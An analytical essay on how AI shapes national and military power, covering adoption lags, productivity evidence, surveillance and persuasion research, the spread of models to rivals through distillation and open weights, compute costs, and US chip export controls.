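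Russia's experience with electricity shows why a military's enthusiasm for a technology may not be enough. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. Russian units sent orders by radio without properly encrypting them, so the Germans knew their plans, and the Germans took about 100,000 prisoners.

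To check whether Russia was simply poor or badly organised, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. The comparison is clever but imperfect, because Russia depended on Germany for submarine engines and lost that supply when war broke out.

Electricity's full effect on manufacturing came about four decades after the first practical dynamos. Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s, so on the same timetable AI would have its greatest military effects around the 2050s. They acknowledge some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies take effect sooner. If the lag were half as long, those effects would come in the early 2030s, within the working life of equipment that armies are buying now.

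A long average delay can also hide important early uses. In the First World War, British radio intelligence did more than anything else to defeat German submarines, according to one assessment that Ding and Dafoe cite. Britain also helped bring the United States into the war by decoding the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico. Heinrich Hertz had demonstrated radio waves only about 30 years earlier, and most armies were still far from fully electrified. AI could similarly gain great weight in hacking long before it changes most military work.

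Such uses are hard to predict. In 1904 Bradley Fiske, the American officer who did most to promote electricity in the navy, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Others expected electric death rays. Ding and Dafoe therefore doubted in 2021 that anyone could foresee AI's main military effects, but they expected communications, intelligence, logistics and cyber operations to matter more than new weapons. American forces have used AI in Iran mostly in headquarters, which fits that expectation so far.

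### When being first is not enough

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explains differences in adoption by an innovation's financial cost and by how much it disrupts an organisation's idea of its main task and the careers of its most powerful members.

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but valued it mainly for launching planes to spot targets for battleships. Its admirals had made their careers in battleships and were the best in the world at using them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack by itself.

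By this reasoning, software that helps analysts watch drone video is easier to adopt than an aircraft that replaces pilots, because the software threatens nobody's status. The US military declined to fund further work on the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, and Horowitz attributes this to bureaucratic resistance.

How long the first adopter keeps its advantage depends on how quickly others can follow. Horowitz expected the advantage to be short if military AI stayed close to commercial AI, and longer if it relied on secret military research or very expensive computing. Ding and Dafoe object that getting a copy of an algorithm doesn't amount to adopting AI, any more than buying a single dynamo amounted to adopting electricity. Both points can be true, because a rival might obtain a good model within months and still take ten years to organise an army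 around it.

### AI as "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known recent version of the argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will shape AI's effects, and that those effects will take decades to transform the economy. The term does not imply that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

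They divide the process into four stages. Researchers improve models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations, laws and industries adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the slowest. A better model therefore does little to speed up the process if people are still working out how to use the previous one.

In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing deployment with adoption. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but nearly a year after it released its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use then rose sharply in August 2025, when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. So a better product can remove some barriers to adoption very quickly.

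Unreliable agents are harder to fix. In the keynote speech *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan compares two agents that are both 70 per cent accurate. One always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a company can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. The other has a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, so somebody has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team found that over about two years, models' accuracy rose sharply while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

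In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, now with Rishi Bommasani, restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* as they founded a research organisation (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They keep the central claim that human and organisational change will set the pace, but they give much more attention to AI that improves itself. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to this and barely discussed it, though they admitted that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. They now take it seriously enough to measure progress towards it.

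Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say that adapting will require "dramatic institutional change". They still see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

Their example of a bottleneck is the clinical trial, which can take years however quickly AI finds a promising drug. They think analysts should start from this delay and ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could shorten it. This is sensible, but it makes a forecast of "decades" less secure. If governments can ease a bottleneck, the speed of adoption depends partly on their choices, and a state that reforms its institutions early could pull ahead.

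### What AI has done to output and jobs so far

American economic figures show a boom in building AI but not yet in using it. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth to an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, partly because of AI-driven business investment. If AI were already making most workers much more productive, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. It was only 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). That is close to the average since the 1940s.

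Slow growth in productivity does not prove that the eventual effect will be small. Companies spend time and money reorganising before they see the benefits. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

Programmers adopted AI early, so their work gives a better idea of what happens next. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

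Narayanan's keynote offers an explanation. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, total output rises by 27 per cent (1 ÷ (0.67 + 0.33 ÷ 2.8) = 1.27). That is close to the 30 per cent that the researchers found, though coding activity is not quite the same as coding speed, and part of the match may be luck.

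Managers can speed up adoption if they insist on it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reversed did not rise. But a proposed change is an intermediate product, and the study does not show that customers got twice as much useful software.

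Evidence of AI's effect on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment there has not clearly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

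This pattern would make sense if firms were handing simple tasks to AI but had not yet reorganised the rest of their work. A defence ministry can infer little about national power from it, because a company that stops hiring junior staff may be producing more with AI or just cutting costs.

### Monitoring and persuading populations

A government may gain power over its own population sooner than it gains a more productive economy. Watching people used to take many staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or about one for every 180 East Germans. Software can now transcribe calls, recognise faces and search messages. A state that already has cameras, phone records and a large police force needs to change relatively little to use this software.

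The best evidence on the political effect comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. Good weather usually brings more people out to protest, but it had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the weather does not depend on what the police do. However, local governments may have taken other measures at the same time, and the systems in the study were much less capable than current ones.

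Democracies face a related question about what their own agencies may do. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The refusal shows that the government would not accept this limit on surveillance from a supplier, but it does not show that any agency planned such surveillance.

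Experiments show that AI can change political opinions, at least in conversations that people have agreed to. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot. Likely Trump voters who talked to one that supported Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of political advertisements tested in earlier elections.

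*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, but that would not deter a government that wanted to spread propaganda.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The best direct test so far partly contradicts them. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer a quiz correctly while a person or a model tried to steer them. The model was more persuasive than the humans, even when steering people towards wrong answers, which cost them money.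 But the human persuaders were not trained professionals, and choosing a wrong quiz answer is a much smaller act against one's own interests than joining a riot.

The main obstacle to mass persuasion is getting people's attention. A foreign government cannot make voters spend ten minutes talking to its chatbot, and rival campaigns can use the same models. A government that controls the country's most popular chatbot has a much easier task, because people already ask that chatbot questions.

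### Cheap prediction and human judgement

Whether AI reduces the need for skilled people depends on which part of a decision it takes over. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay describe AI as a technology that makes prediction easy. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank, and "judgement" to mean deciding what matters and how much.

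Suppose an air-defence officer sees an unidentified aircraft that could be a bomber or an airliner. If the officer thinks shooting down an airliner would be nine times as bad as letting a bomber through, it makes sense to fire only when the aircraft is more than 90 per cent likely to be a bomber (9 ÷ 10). If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent. A better model estimates the chance more accurately, but no amount of radar data can show how bad each mistake would be.

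When the price of one thing falls, people usually want more of whatever is used with it. Similarly, as AI makes prediction easier, good judgement and good data become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation to work best where data is plentiful and the aim is clear, as in routine supply. In war, data is often scarce and aims are often unclear, and an enemy has good reason to corrupt the data.

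M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, takes this further in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Many more people can now produce sophisticated assessments and plausible plans with AI, so writing them may no longer distinguish an expert. Smith argues that this makes judgement more important. The war with Iran supports his argument, since American commanders had plenty of targets but no good way to make Iran's leaders give in.

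However, Smith asks, with good reason, whether AI might eventually exercise judgement too. The economic argument works only while machines cannot. A model that studied thousands of decisions by air-defence officers could estimate how they weigh the risk of shooting down an airliner against the risk of letting a bomber through, then apply the same weights to new cases. It would have fewer relevant examples to learn from in an unprecedented crisis, which is when a leader's judgement matters most.

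If people keep making the judgements, AI will add most to the power of states with capable officers and leaders, and it will work only as fast as those people can decide. That limit disappears if states come to trust machines with judgement, and a government that insists on human decisions may then fear falling behind.

### Can AI agents do the work of adoption?

AI agents can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, test it, and teach employees how to use it, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory or train its workers. Agents might therefore remove much of the delay that Ding, Narayanan and others expect. Ding replies in the 2024 interview that real deployment will still be messy and will need people to monitor systems and reorganise work. But he allows that adopting AI agents may mostly require communicating with them well. If so, a country would need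 fewer of the engineers his theory depends on.

Two software projects show how much agents can already do. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work. That engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

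Both companies have an interest in success stories, since Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot. Even so, the projects are strong evidence against the idea that large, old programs must be slow to change. Many banks, ministries and armed forces put off new systems for years because replacing the old software is expensive and risky.

Rewriting a program is also an unusually good task for an agent. The old version shows exactly what the new one should do, and engineers can run the same tests on both. Users may not notice any difference or need retraining. In this respect, a rewrite resembles the first stage of factory electrification, when owners only swapped the engine. They had no old version to copy for the redesign that brought the larger gains.

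Agents can help with redesign too, but they can shorten only some of the steps. An army might need a year to write a new logistics system, a year to train people on it and a year to change its regulations. If agents cut the first step to one month, the total falls from 36 months to 25. If they also halve the training time, it falls to 19. After that, better programming can save at most one more month, and the largest remaining delay is the year it takes to change the regulations.

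How soon AI gains strategic weight in a field therefore depends on what has to change besides software. The timings below are rough estimates for an organisation that already has a capable model.

| Field | What else has to change | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws, rewriting programs | Little, if tests can check the result | Days to months |
| Searching intelligence, monitoring a population | Access to data, some staff training | Months to a few years |
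| Planning and supply in a headquarters | Training, secure networks, trust in the system | Years |
| Making drones, missiles and ships | Factories, parts, skilled workers | Years to decades |
| Developing medicines | Trials, manufacturing, regulators' approval | Years, less in an emergency |
| Replacing pilots or commanders | Careers, doctrine, law on who is responsible | Years to decades |

The argument from slow adoption is strong for industrial power and weak for hacking. In the first two rows of the table, a country with a better model can benefit before its rivals catch up, so invention matters a great deal. Further down, a lead of a few months in AI matters much less, and a country with more factories or better training could overtake the inventor.

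War can shorten the longer adoption times. British factories could not have gone from a handful of aircraft to 30,000 a year in peacetime, when nobody would have paid for them. The US Navy fully accepted radio only when the First World War, acts of Congress and presidential orders forced it to. An army that looks slow to adopt AI now might change much faster once it is losing a war.

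## How an AI advantage spreads to rivals

A country with a better AI model than its rivals keeps that advantage only until they get one as good. Diffusion, the spread of a capability to other states and actors, happens by several routes, and each still requires the rival to supply something itself.

| Route | What the rival gets | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Ideas and methods | Data, chips, and practical details that papers omit |
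| Open-weight release | A complete trained model | Chips to run it and the skill to build the next one |
| Distillation | Much of a stronger model's behaviour on the questions asked | A base model to train, and chips |
| Theft | Weights, code or plans | Chips, and people who understand the stolen material |
| Moving staff | Know-how, including which experiments failed | Chips, data and a team |
| Falling costs | The chance to train an equal model independently | Money, data and skilled staff |

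AI companies now publish much less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They thought that by then new ways to train models efficiently were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

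It is hard to stop skilled workers from taking what they know to a rival. Britain once banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machines there largely from memory. An AI researcher can similarly remember which few of a hundred ideas worked, so a new employer doesn't have to test the rest.

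### What distillation copies

A developer can train a base model on a stronger model's answers. This method, called distillation, works even if the stronger model's weights stay secret. If the answers include reasoning, the base model can also learn the intermediate steps. The developer saves money because imitating a good solution takes much less computing than discovering one by trial and error.

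*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes a 2023 Stanford project that spent $600 to produce a model that followed instructions about as well as one that cost $82,000 to train. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the Stanford team started from the weights of Llama, which Meta had already paid to train. The $600 covered only the work of improving Llama's behaviour with answers from an OpenAI model.

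Elbaum calls distillation a major driver of the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models but does not measure how much it contributes. Chinese developers also do original research and benefit from falling costs. Cutting off their access to American models would partly test how much distillation matters. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of a crackdown on distillation and limits on chip exports. But if the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell which of the two caused it.

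### Why falling costs help followers and leaders

Pilz and colleagues model the effect of falling costs in two steps. Hardware turns a sum of money into a number of computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

*performance = algorithms(hardware(money))*

As both steps become more efficient over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given sum also buys better performance, so the richest developers can reach higher levels than before (the performance effect).

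The cost of training AI has fallen quickly. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends cut training costs by a factor of about 3.6 each year (1.41 × 2.52). For language models, the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 price, a drop by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

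Suppose a new capability costs $270 million to train and the cost falls threefold each year.

| Year | Cost of the original capability | What the leader's $270 million would have cost to match in year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $270 million | $270 million |
| 1 | $90 million | $810 million |
| 2 | $30 million | $2.4 billion |
| 3 | $10 million | $7.3 billion |
| 5 | $1.1 million | $66 billion |

By year three, a buyer with $10 million can afford the capability that originally cost the leader $270 million. But the leader, still spending $270 million, can now train a model that would have cost $7.3 billion at the start, so the buyer remains three years behind.

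The lag also depends on spending. If the leader doubles its budget every year and the buyer does not, the lag grows to just over four years by year six. If both double their budgets, it shrinks to 1.8 years, because both move along the same path faster. Leaders have in fact raised their spending sharply. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

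A leader benefits less from the performance effect when a task has a ceiling. Software has recognised more than 99 per cent of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves accuracy by almost nothing, and everyone else has caught up. A small lead stays valuable where only relative performance matters, as in financial trading and, to some extent, hacking.

Another assumption of the model, that the biggest spenders discover new capabilities first, may not hold in biology. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, so a small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous model of that kind.

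### How far behind the followers are

Measured gaps are much shorter than three years because followers can spend heavily, distil models and download them, as well as wait for prices to fall. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It counted back from each day to the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, up from three in its previous study.

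This method favours open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the scores. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score higher. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the 14 points a year Epoch has measured.

In hacking, the lag between open-weight models and the frontier seems to have shortened and then levelled off. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a July estimate of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025. In October, an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at six to seven months. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure does not prove that the lag grew again.

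According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found a similar gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It concluded that the model was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI used a method from school examinations, estimating both each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

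On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model was only about two months behind. CAISI found a larger gap, largely because it included tests that developers could not prepare for. In one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test of translating programs from one language to another, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's scored 78. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust, even though CAISI is part of a rival government, because it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

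*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may not set them up well.

Comparisons of scores give a much smaller gap. Elbaum cites a lead of 2.7 per cent for the best American model on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17 per cent in 2023, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the overall gap at around 3 per cent. Arena rates models by people's votes between pairs of answers, on a scale like chess ratings. The scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without any change in the models. A lag in months is more useful to a government that wants to know how long it has to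 prepare. For released models, six to eight months is a better estimate than three or four.

### Amazon's Ergo

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and other long tasks. The company tested it on programming tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65.4 per cent of them and Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 solved 85.3 per cent. Ergo therefore solved about 77 per cent as many tasks as Opus 5.5. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that it did so at a tenth of the cost.

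Ergo costs $1.41 per attempt, which implies about $14 for Opus 5.5. Dividing by the success rates gives about $2.20 per solved task for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus 5.5. But an engineer may have to check every attempt. If each check costs $40, both models come to about $63 per solved task, and if checks cost more than $40, Opus 5.5 is cheaper. Ergo's price advantage is largest where software can test the answer automatically.

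The gap between Ergo and Opus 5.5 is wider on harder work. Ergo solved 20.5 per cent of Amazon's test of very long tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 60.1 per cent, with almost the same results on a public set of scientific tasks. Yet Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a public programming test. A rival that downloads Ergo gets most of the frontier's ability at routine programming, but about a third of it at the long projects that would matter most for automating research.

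### Secret models and scarce computers

Epoch's index leaves out models without enough public test results, and companies do not always release their best models. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. If the leading company's internal model is four months ahead of its public one, a seven-month lag between public models means an actual lag of eleven months. But followers may hold back models too. If the follower's internal model is two months ahead of its public one, the actual lag would fall to nine months.

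A secret model adds to a state's power only if someone uses it for that purpose. The company might use it to speed up its own research, or an intelligence agency might get early access. Otherwise, the extra months give the company a technical lead but don't yet change what the state can do.

Copied weights are also useless without chips to run them on. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At one byte per parameter, one copy would fill the memory of eight of Nvidia's H200 processors. A ministry could easily afford those eight, which could serve many users at once, but a large workforce of AI agents would need far more.

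Amazon charges $3 per million tokens that Ergo writes. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and produces. A million agents each writing 50 tokens a second, day and night, would produce 4.3 trillion tokens a day, at a cost of about $4.7 billion a year. Even a buyer with enough money might not be able to get that many tokens, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the computing capacity to supply them.

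Military headquarters need much less computing power than automated research does. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that American use of AI in the Iran campaign peaked at roughly 20 billion tokens a day, which would cost at most $60,000 a day at Ergo's price. A chip shortage could therefore stop a rival from automating its research on a large scale, but would do little to stop it from using a copied model to plan strikes.

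An older model may also be good enough to do harm. In October, Epoch AI's researchers reported that they had used GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model months behind the frontier, to turn Mozilla's published security fixes into working attacks on Firefox before users received the update. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### How the scarce part moves

Any number of people can use the same algorithm or copied model at once, but a chip in use at one laboratory is unavailable to another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes chips much easier to keep from others than data, algorithms or trained models. As good models spread, an advantage in AI therefore depends more on what rivals cannot copy.

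AI as a whole can become more important strategically while one part of it becomes less important. Suppose that in year one only country A has a model that can do useful engineering, and A has enough chips to run 100,000 agents. Country B can't run any, and the whole difference comes from A's better model. By year four both countries have the same model, but A has chips for 10 million agents and B has chips for 2 million. A's lead has grown from 100,000 agents to 8 million, and it now comes entirely from having more chips.

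Chips may not remain the main constraint. If A could power only 3 million agents, its other chips would sit idle, and a new power station would be worth more to it than another chip factory. If its companies and ministries had only enough skilled staff to direct 1 million agents, training more staff would take priority.

Each of these changes favours different countries. A shortage of advanced chips helps the United States and the allies that design and make them. A shortage of electricity would help China, which generates more than twice as much as the United States. A shortage of data may help a much smaller country such as Ukraine, which has years of drone footage from combat that a richer country at peace cannot record for itself.

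Amazon is adjusting to this by giving away its Ergo model and charging to run it, in effect betting that customers will find fast computing harder to get than a good model. According to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026), Ergo's fastest mode runs on Amazon's own new chips and produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with a little over 400 in the standard service. Someone who downloads the weights does not get that speed. The licence also requires companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Amazon before selling access to the model.

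Good model design can also become scarce again. A company that discovered a much better algorithm and kept it secret would have an advantage that rivals could not match with any number of chips. More efficient models also reduce the need for chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. A government that spends ten years securing one part of the supply chain may find that a different part has become the bottleneck.

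### Can defence spending help middle powers catch up?

The United States and China dominate frontier AI, but other countries may not need to match them there. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) divides the competition into three parallel races: to build the best models, to spread AI through the economy, and to find new applications. Bego argues that high defence spending could help smaller countries in the second and third races. Governments would become reliable customers for local companies, which would use the income to grow and later sell to civilians. Silicon Valley began partly this way, with military contracts for semiconductors.

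Bego cites an estimate that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Ukraine has more than 200 companies involved in making AI-powered drones, according to Späth. These companies have frequent contact with soldiers who use their products in battle, which gives them an advantage in the race to find applications.

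Defence spending is unlikely to produce a rival to the best American models, because large American technology companies invested over $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, about 40 times what the start-ups raised. The comparison with Silicon Valley is also weaker than it looks, because the Pentagon was a single enormous customer, whereas European governments have separate budgets and often prefer domestic suppliers. A company may have to win a dozen small contracts to reach the same scale. Some of the money will also go abroad, as it did when NATO bought Palantir's Maven.

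Bego acknowledges that the forecast is speculative and that separate national systems may not work together. That would be a serious problem for an alliance, whose armies need to share data in a war. A fall in AI companies' share prices could help smaller countries by drawing investors towards cheaper open models, but it could also reduce funding for the companies that release them.

Späth thinks that practically no country outside the United States and China can control every layer of AI, however much it spends, and that smaller countries should instead practise "managed dependency", choosing their suppliers carefully and using more than one where they can. Späth believes this can work because open models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. But Späth describes AI as a race between the United States and China in which the winner takes the prize. The evidence for that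 is weaker, since a seven-month lead has not yet enabled either country to shut the other out.

For most middle powers, following Späth's advice is more realistic than trying to build a frontier model. A country can also bargain if it makes something others cannot replace. The Netherlands, for example, probably has more influence over AI through ASML's lithography machines than it could gain by building its own chatbot. But a strategy based on open models works only while foreign companies keep releasing them. If they stopped, a country could still use the copies it had downloaded, but these would fall further behind with each new closed model.

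## Today's controls on AI and what each assumes

Governments try to slow the spread of AI by restricting whatever they think a rival cannot get elsewhere. American officials have mostly restricted chips, although they also wrote a rule on model weights and once cut off foreign access to two models. China has proposed restricting know-how. Each control assumes that AI's strategic weight lies in what it restricts, and it achieves little if that assumption is wrong or stops being true.

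The people setting these controls see the stakes as enormous. President Trump told reporters in July 2026 that "whoever wins with AI is going to win," according to The Cipher Brief's *The Nvidia Case Exposes a Double Standard in U.S. Export Enforcement* (2026).

### Keeping advanced chips from China

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to send China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, and it normally refuses to grant one. The policy assumes that building frontier AI requires enormous amounts of compute, and that China will need many years to make enough chips of its own.

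The 2022 limit applied to chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by legally selling China the H800, which computed about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap with a limit based mainly on "total processing performance". This is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, which is above the main limit of 4,800.

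Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only about 2,400 but had fast memory, a particularly useful feature for running a model. In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of that kind of memory when sold separately, to keep Chinese chipmakers from buying it for their designs.

These controls have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on just 2,048 H800s, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. Without the controls, the gap might have closed, or Chinese companies might have worked less hard on efficiency. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the size of the controls' effect is uncertain.

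### Selling China an older chip

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it scored more than six times as high as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions in January. An exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Shipments to China cannot exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.

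BIS wrote that such conditions should keep China's computing capacity from exceeding America's. The cap alone cannot do that, because it applies to one product at a time and does not count the chips China makes itself.

Trump also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on these chips, which must enter the United States for testing, so the government takes a share of each sale. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the tariff and the new export rule fit together closely. The policy assumes that the United States gains more from the income and Chinese dependence that older chips bring than China gains in power from having them.

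Critics object that China is short of compute, so even older chips help it. The usual reply is that Chinese developers would otherwise buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that a Huawei system with 384 chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system but used almost four times as much electricity, or about 2.3 times as much for each calculation. China can supply that extra electricity more easily than most countries.

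Chip production was the tighter limit. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Those figures are old, and Chinese factories have had a strong incentive to expand.

The reply also assumes that Beijing will let Chinese companies stay dependent on American chips. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, Chinese regulators told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip that American export rules allowed.

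### Smuggled and rented chips

On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the US Justice Department said it had broken up a smuggling network. The network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

The total flow may be far larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis data showing more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. The gigawatt figure is one research firm's estimate, but even a tenth of it would mean about 20 times as many chips as in the Justice Department's case.

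The issue became a scandal in autumn 2026. Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive but had returned by 4 December. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company.

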